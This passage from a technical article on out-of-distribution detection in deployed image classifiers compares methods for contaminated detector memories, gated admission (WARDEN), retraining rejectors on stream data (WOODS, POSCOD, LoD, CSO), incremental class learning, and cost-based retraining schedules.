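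In streams where unknown images arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the total, detectors with a memory lost an average of 0.163 AUROC compared with the same detectors without one. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. With bursts and π = 1%, all 96 combinations got worse. Adding fewer images reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. In a smaller test, the loss was 0.08 when the detector added 5% of each batch and 0.37 when it added half.

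TINS probably coped so much better with long runs of known images because of its rule for adding images. It adds a word only when an image's score crosses a fixed limit, so it may add nothing from a batch of ordinary shoes. The words it has already learned can still affect what it adds later, though, because they are included in the score.

### Admitting images only on frozen evidence

Balachandran's remedy, called WARDEN, never consults the memory when deciding what to add to it:

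1. Before deployment, engineers set aside a reserve of known images, which never changes.
2. For each new image, the software computes a p-value, roughly the fraction of the reserve with an unknown score at least as high. The score comes from the original detector.
3. It converts the p-value into a measure of evidence, e = 0.1·p^(−0.9), which is larger for more unusual images.
4. In a batch of K images, it finds the largest k for which the k-th highest value of e is at least K/(δk), and adds those k images. With δ = 10%, the expected fraction of known images among each batch's additions is at most 10%.

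An ordinary shoe has the same chance of entering whether the memory is clean or contaminated, so mistakes can't reinforce each other. The rule is strict because, with batches of 64 and a reserve of 1,500 images, no p-value can be smaller than 1/1,501, which limits e to about 72. An image would need an e of 640 to be added on its own, so the software ignores a single dog and adds images only when at least nine in the batch are extremely unusual.

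In the main experiments, known images made up at most 11.1% of the memory, compared with over 90% without the gate. The gate also worked when Balachandran simulated an attacker who moved the features of unknown images towards those of known ones. No known images entered the memory under the stronger attacks, but the detection rate fell from 62% to 0.4% because the unknown images had become almost indistinguishable from known ones.

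The protected memory was nearly useless for detection. WARDEN ranks images by the original score, so its AUROC equals that of the frozen detector by design. It also rejects images that resemble the memory, but this uses up part of the allowance for false rejections, so it has to apply a stricter threshold to the original score. In the median test, its detection rate for unknown images was 11 percentage points lower than that of the frozen score alone with the whole allowance. Balachandran acknowledges this and presents WARDEN as a safety measure. An operator with similar features would do better to leave the detector frozen, but the results for TINS suggest that learning can help a vision-language model when unknown images aren't too rare.

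The gate also relies on the reserve looking like the known images that arrive today. If a new camera gives every shoe a higher unknown score, the gate will treat more shoes as unknown. The engineers will then need to replace the reserve with recent photographs that someone has checked.

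## When should the classifier be retrained, and on what?

A system that updates itself after every batch changes before anyone has checked what it is learning. Engineers can instead choose when to retrain it and which images to collect for retraining. "Retraining" can mean any of three repairs, each suited to a different change in the stream. In the table, "rejector" means the part of the system that scores and rejects images.

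| What has changed | Repair | New data needed | Effect on the unknown share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood of irrelevant images, such as pets | Retrain the rejector | Unlabelled uploads, or images that reviewers marked as unknown | None |
| One new kind of image that keeps coming back, such as belts | Add a class | Labelled photographs of belts | Falls |
| Known classes look different, for example in dim light | Refresh the known classes | Recent labelled photographs of shoes, dresses and bags | None |

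Adding a class lowers π, the share of unknown images, because an image is unknown only if its class is not on the classifier's list. If 25% of uploads are unknown and 60% of those show belts, adding "belts" cuts π to 10% even though the uploads themselves haven't changed. If a closed-set classifier is 80% accurate on every class, including the new one, its accuracy over all uploads rises from 60% to 72%. With the usual error rates (5% false rejection, 50% false acceptance), the review queue shrinks from 1,625 to 950 per 10,000 images.

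The gain from adding a class depends on how concentrated the unknown images are. If they were spread evenly over a thousand kinds of object, adding a class for one kind would lower the unknown share π from 25% to only 24.975%. A high unknown share alone is therefore not a reason to add a class.

### Learning a rejector from the stream

A busy site receives unknown images in its normal traffic, but they are unlabelled and mixed with ordinary products. *Improving robustness of classifiers by training against live traffic* (Sricharan, Saketh and Srivastava, 2018) uses the network's confidence to guess which images are unknown. It applies the outlier-exposure penalty on confident predictions to every image in the traffic, multiplied by a weight that falls as the network's top probability m rises. With the paper's setting, the weight appears to be 2/(1 + exp(10·m)), although the brackets in the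 printed formula are ambiguous. If a ten-class network gives every class the same probability (m = 10%), the image gets a weight of 0.54. The dog that the first section's classifier classified as a shoe with 84.4% confidence would get about 0.0004, so it would hardly affect the training at first.

On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unknown images, the method still raised the share of images sorted correctly from 68% to 99.9%, on a test with equal numbers of known and unknown images. Much of this gain came from feedback. As the network becomes less sure about house numbers, their weights rise, and training lowers its confidence in them further. With the weights frozen at their starting values, the share reached only 90%. Sricharan and colleagues say they have not yet investigated when this loop could do harm. In the previous section, some detectors' memories filled with known images, which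 shows one way the loop could go wrong.

The weighting matters most when the classifier has little to learn from the traffic. When the traffic contained no unknown images, a constant weight reduced the area under the precision-recall curve for labelling CIFAR-10 images from 0.877 to 0.792, while the varying weight gave 0.873. The experiments cover only traffic in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the images are unknown. Sricharan and colleagues recommend updating the classifier periodically, and advise against training on traffic at all if it changes so fast that the collected images no longer match the ones that arrive next.

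WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, doesn't have to guess which images are unknown. In the second section's notation, a system accepts this fraction of the stream:

(1 − π)(1 − FR) + π·FA

If training holds the false rejection rate FR at 5%, the first term can't change, so the only way to accept fewer stream images is to accept fewer unknown ones. WOODS therefore solves a constrained problem:

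minimise the fraction of stream images accepted, subject to

- rejecting at most a fraction α of the labelled known images, and
- keeping the classification error on those images below a set limit.

The training program starts from an ordinary trained classifier and replaces each count with a smooth loss. It adds a penalty for breaking either limit and, after each round of training, increases the penalty for any limit the network still breaks.

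All of this assumes that known images in the stream look like the labelled ones. Suppose a new phone camera blurs every shoe. WOODS would learn to reject blurred shoes, because it penalizes accepting them but measures false rejections only on the old, sharp photographs. When the known classes have changed in appearance, engineers should refresh the labelled images of those classes before retraining the rejector.

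### Why rare unknown images teach little

Suppose a better rejector would lower the false acceptance rate from 50% to 10%. Among 10,000 uploads, it would reject 1,000 more unknown images at π = 25%, but only 40 more at π = 1%. At both shares, the number of falsely rejected known images varies by chance by about 20 either way. The improvement would therefore be obvious at π = 25% but hard to distinguish from chance at π = 1%.

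Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound with the same pattern. With n labelled images and m stream images, the loss on unknown images exceeds the best achievable value by at most

c·(ε_n + ε_m)/π

where c is a constant and the terms ε_n and ε_m shrink as the numbers of images grow, typically with their square roots. Going from π = 25% to π = 1% makes the bound 25 times as large, and bringing it back down would take about 625 times as many images of both kinds. Real systems may need far fewer, since this is only an upper limit. The proof also covers just two known classes and networks too limited to memorise their training images. Deep networks can memorise, and the paper relies on a low learning rate, penalties on large weights and the classification task itself to discourage it.

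POSCOD, the small model with which Franc and colleagues estimated the likelihood ratio g(x) in the threshold section, shows how the signal fades. With equal numbers of labelled known images and stream images in its training set, the odds that image x came from the stream are

(1 − π) + π·g(x)

For an ordinary shoe with g = 0.01 and a dog with g = 5, this gives:

| Unknown share in the collected images | Chance that the shoe came from the stream | Chance that the dog did |
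|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 75% |
| 25% | 43% | 67% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 51.0% |

In the last row, the model has to learn a difference of about one percentage point.

The formula also limits the probability that an image came from the labelled set, since the stream contains ordinary shoes too. With equal numbers, the limit is 1/(2 − π), or 57% at π = 25%. The usual sigmoid output can exceed this limit and approach 100%, so Franc and colleagues use 1/(1 + a + exp(w·φ(x) + b)) instead, where φ(x) are the image's features and the program learns a, b and w. The limit of this function is 1/(1 + a), so the fitted a also gives an estimate of π, which is 1 − a when the two sets are equally large. As in the section on measuring π, this estimate requires that no part of the unknown group looks exactly like the known classes.

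The experiment varied the share of unknown images among the collected images and kept the test the same. The measure, also used in the threshold section, combines wrong labels with false acceptances, so lower is better.

| Unknown images | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Softmax alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 17.2 | 13.9 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 17.5 |
| NINCO (near) | 12.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 13.6 |
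| iNaturalist (far) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 9.4 |

With plant photographs from iNaturalist, retraining on a collection that is 10% unknown helps almost as much as retraining on one that is 50% unknown. With SSB-hard, nearly all the benefit is gone at 10%. The true decline may be steeper, because the paper's figures for lower shares may have been tuned on the test images. Its 50% column for this comparison repeats figures that were tuned that way, so the 50% figures above are the untuned ones from elsewhere in the paper. Franc and colleagues expect POSCOD to fail when the share of unknown images is close to zero.

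*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives every stream image the same extra label, as if "stream" were a class of its own, and trains the network on these images together with the known classes. If shoes are a known class and dogs are not, the loss for a dog in the stream falls quickly, while the loss for a shoe stays high because its "stream" label conflicts with the labelled shoes. After training, a standard clustering program splits the stream images into two groups by their average loss, and the low-loss group serves as examples of unknown images for a new rejector.

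The paper compares several methods at three shares of unknown images. The table shows average false acceptance rates at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. In the first three columns of figures, the unknown images come from different collections than the known ones. In the last three, they come from the same collection but belong to different classes.

| Method | Other, 10% | Other, 50% | Other, 90% | Same, 10% | Same, 50% | Same, 90% |
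|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure using the stream | 18.9% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 36.7% | 26.0% | 20.1% |
| WOODS | 7.8% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 37.9% | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| SAL | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| LoD | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 13.4% | 12.9% | 12.6% |

SAL (2024) uses a score to pick out likely unknown images, then trains on them. The share of unknown images within this range barely affects either SAL or LoD, and the difficulty of the classes matters far more. On Tiny ImageNet, LoD still accepted 45% of unknown images when they made up 90% of the stream.

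None of these tests used a share of unknown images below 10%, where LoD may well have trouble because it always splits the stream into two groups. If 9,900 of 10,000 uploads are ordinary products, it could easily separate typical shoes from odd ones instead of known images from unknown ones. Applied work also tends to choose an easier, higher share. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks (2026)*, which tested WOODS on photographs of diseased plants, assumed that about half of the collected images were unknown.

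A site with few unknown images could collect only the images its classifier rejects. With the usual error rates, this raises the unknown share of the training collection from 1% to 9%. However, the known images in this collection are the odd-looking ones, so a rejector trained to tell the collection from typical shoes would reject odd-looking shoes even more often. Engineers could reduce this bias by comparing the rejected images only with labelled images that also scored above the rejection threshold. If reviewers label the rejected images anyway, training on those labels is simpler.

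### Retraining again and again on a few images

Hospitals may see only a handful of unknown images a week. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed a rejector called CSO that starts with none and retrains as they accumulate:

1. Before deployment, compute an unknown score from an image's average distance to its two nearest training images, using a Mahalanobis distance at four layers of a network.
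2. When new images arrive, use the current rejector to sort all deployment images so far into known and unknown. The threshold accepts 95% of the training images.
3. Build a cautious score, σ_in(x) − λ·σ_out(x). Here σ_in is the distance to known images and σ_out the distance to those judged unknown. The weight λ is small while the unknown group is too small to describe reliably, and zero if it is empty.
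4. Train an ordinary two-class network on the same two groups.
5. Average the two scores, giving the network a weight of N/300 (at most 1), where N is the number of images judged unknown. Return to step 2 when more images arrive.

With 30 images judged unknown, the network has a tenth of the say, and with 300 it takes over completely.

CSO was tested on healthy chest X-rays with diseased ones as unknown, on finger X-rays with other body parts as unknown, and on healthy retinas with severe diabetic damage as unknown. The figures are AUROCs averaged over all rounds.

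| | Chest | Fingers | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown share | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Rounds × images per round | 10 × 50 | 5 × 100 | 5 × 50 |
| Fixed Mahalanobis detector | 85.3% | 90.8% | 78.1% |
| SAL | 58.3% | 56.6% | 67.3% |
| CSO | 90.9% | 91.8% | 83.1% |

With at most 100 unknown images, CSO gained between one and six points over the fixed detector. SAL, which did very well with large collections, was far worse than the fixed detector. Three other methods that learn from the deployment images were also far worse, on average over the three tests. An operator with a few dozen unknown images should therefore be careful about switching to a method whose published results come from thousands.

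Doorenbos and colleagues also varied the unknown share on the chest X-rays while keeping ten unknown images in every round. All the methods that learn from deployment did better at higher shares, so the share matters as well as the number of unknown images. The sorting in step 2 probably explains this. If the rejector rejects half of the ten unknown images and 5% of the known ones, the proportion of rejected images that are truly unknown is 91% at π = 50%, 53% at π = 10% and 9% at π = 1%.

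Their test did not go below 10% unknown images. At 1%, the rule in step 5 would look risky because it also counts known images rejected by mistake. The network would take over after about 5,500 images, and about 275 of the 300 "unknown" images it had learned from would actually be known. Re-sorting in each round might correct some of these mistakes or repeat them.

### Adding a class without losing the old ones

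Someone has to notice the belts before engineers can add them as a class. Software can group the rejected images by the similarity of their features, and a reviewer can then look at a few images from each group and name it. A group is a candidate for a new class if it keeps growing and its images show the same kind of item. The rejected images don't include belts that the classifier accepted as bags, so engineers should also search the accepted images for close matches to the belts already found, and check the old training photographs for belts under the wrong label.

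Repeated rounds of labelling clearly suit camera traps, because new species turn up at a site. But the study by Jeon and colleagues left out most unknown images, so it can't show how quickly a retrained model would learn to recognise a new species.

Once the belts have labels, the simplest update is to retrain on all the old and new photographs. Training only on belts tends to make the network worse at recognizing the other classes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Incremental methods are designed to avoid this while keeping few or no old images.

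Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, measured how much performance suffers when a classifier is retrained without most of its earlier images. They trained networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, one equal-sized group at a time, and tested the final network on all of them. Methods that store earlier images could keep 2,000 of the 50,000 training images.

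| Training after each new group | Final accuracy, 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all images so far | 70.0% | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| BiC, with a memory | 49.8% | 45.2% | 41.5% |
| LwF, without a memory | 34.1% | 25.6% | 20.3% |

BiC, the best incremental method on average, corrects the network's bias towards recent classes but still lost 20 to 29 points. Fewer and larger updates did less damage, so a site that uses such a method should collect new classes and add several at once.

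The classifier also got worse at rejecting unknown images. With ten groups and the top softmax probability as the score, the average AUROC was 74.5% after training on everything and 64.7% with BiC. Simple scores from the logits were the most reliable across more than 450 combinations of methods. Distance scores such as Mahalanobis mostly did poorly, because each update shifts the features that engineers used to compute the class averages. After any retraining, engineers need to recompute these statistics and reset the threshold on known images that the new network hasn't trained on.

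Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving from Unknown to Known*, designed a method for adding new classes while still rejecting images from unknown ones. Before training, they place many target directions in the feature space, all at equal angles to each other. Each known class gets one, and training pulls that class's images towards it. Leaving the unused directions out of the loss gives unknown images room to spread. Earlier methods pushed known images away from these directions, which tended to squeeze unknown images into the narrow gaps between known classes. A new class can later take an unused direction without displacing the old classes.

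The program sharpens the boundaries in two further ways. It blends each image with images of other classes to create artificial classes near the boundaries, and trains the model to separate the real classes from them. It also makes the loss stricter for old classes, which have only 20 stored images each.

On CIFAR-100, they began with 20 classes and added the others in rounds, using the classes of the next round as unknown images.

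| Method | Accuracy, average over rounds | Accuracy, last round | AUROC, average | AUROC, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with stored images | 47.3% | 36.2% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| LUCIR, an earlier incremental method | 57.2% | 46.2% | 64.2% | 58.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 62.6% | 48.5% | 66.8% | 61.7% |

The new method is better on every measure, but an AUROC of 61.7% is too low for a useful rejector. These networks were trained from scratch on small images, so a classifier that starts from a large pretrained network would probably forget less. Even so, a company that can store its old images has little reason to use an incremental method. Incremental methods make more sense when privacy rules forbid keeping images or the training set is too large to process again.

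Full retraining is also the natural way to update the classifier on known classes. The new photographs should be a random sample of recent uploads, because the rejected photographs show mostly unusual shoes and exclude those that the classifier confidently mislabels. Keeping the old photographs in the training set helps if old conditions return, such as daylight after a dim winter.

### When retraining pays

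Retraining is worth its cost only if the particular repair prevents enough errors before the situation changes again. In this invented example, a site receives 10,000 uploads a day. A wrong label costs 30 cents, a review costs 10 cents, and each of the three repairs costs $3,000. The error rates are the usual ones, and 60% of unknown images show belts.

| Repair | Saving per day at π = 25% | Days to recover the cost | Saving per day at π = 1% | Days to recover the cost |
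|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the rejector, lowering false acceptance from 50% to 10% | $200 | 15 | $8.00 | 375 |
| Add belts as a class | $216 | 14 | $8.60 | 348 |
| Refresh known classes that haven't changed | $0 | never | $0 | never |

In the first row at π = 25%, the new rejector catches 1,000 more unknown images a day. Each catch saves only 20 cents, because a person then has to review the image. In the second row, belts become a known class, and the classifier handles them as well as it handles shoes.

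A two-week craze for pet photographs would end just before a new rejector had paid for itself, so moving the threshold would be the better response. But nobody knows in advance how long a craze will last. One cautious rule is to add up the avoidable cost since the change began and retrain when the total reaches the cost of retraining. If the craze ends before then, the site has spent no more than it would have with perfect foresight. If it continues, the site pays $3,000 in errors and $3,000 for retraining, twice what it would have paid by retraining on the first day. This is the worst the rule can do, provided that retraining works as expected and takes effect at once.

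This rule works well when the unknown share changes. For the rejector, each unknown image adds an average of 8 cents to the avoidable cost, so the total reaches $3,000 after 37,500 unknown images. That takes 15 days at π = 25% and 375 days at π = 1%. If the share moves up and down, the count grows faster or slower. Waiting also provides more unknown images for training the new rejector. To keep the count, the operator needs a running estimate of π, for instance from a small random sample that people label each week. An alarm can prompt someone to investigate, but it doesn't show which repair is needed or whether any repair would save more than it costs.

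Gradual changes in how the known classes look call for a regular schedule instead. Suppose the daily cost of the extra errors grows by k dollars every day until the next retraining, which costs C and resets it to zero. With an interval of T days, the average cost per day is

C/T + k·T/2

which is lowest at T = √(2C/k). If almost all uploads are known and accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points a day, the site makes two more errors each day than the day before, so k is $0.60. The best interval is then √(6,000/0.6), or 100 days, at an average cost of $60 a day. Retraining every 50 or every 200 days would cost $75, so the exact date matters little. At π = 25%, fewer uploads are known, and the best interval lengthens to about 115 days.

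The experiments in this section don't test rules of this kind. Doorenbos and colleagues retrained after a fixed number of images and kept the unknown share constant within each run. In the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, the share of classes still unknown falls from 90% to 10% over ten rounds, but only because the network learns them on a fixed schedule. Neither experiment includes a sudden rise in unknown images between two updates, which is when an operator would have to decide whether to retrain early.
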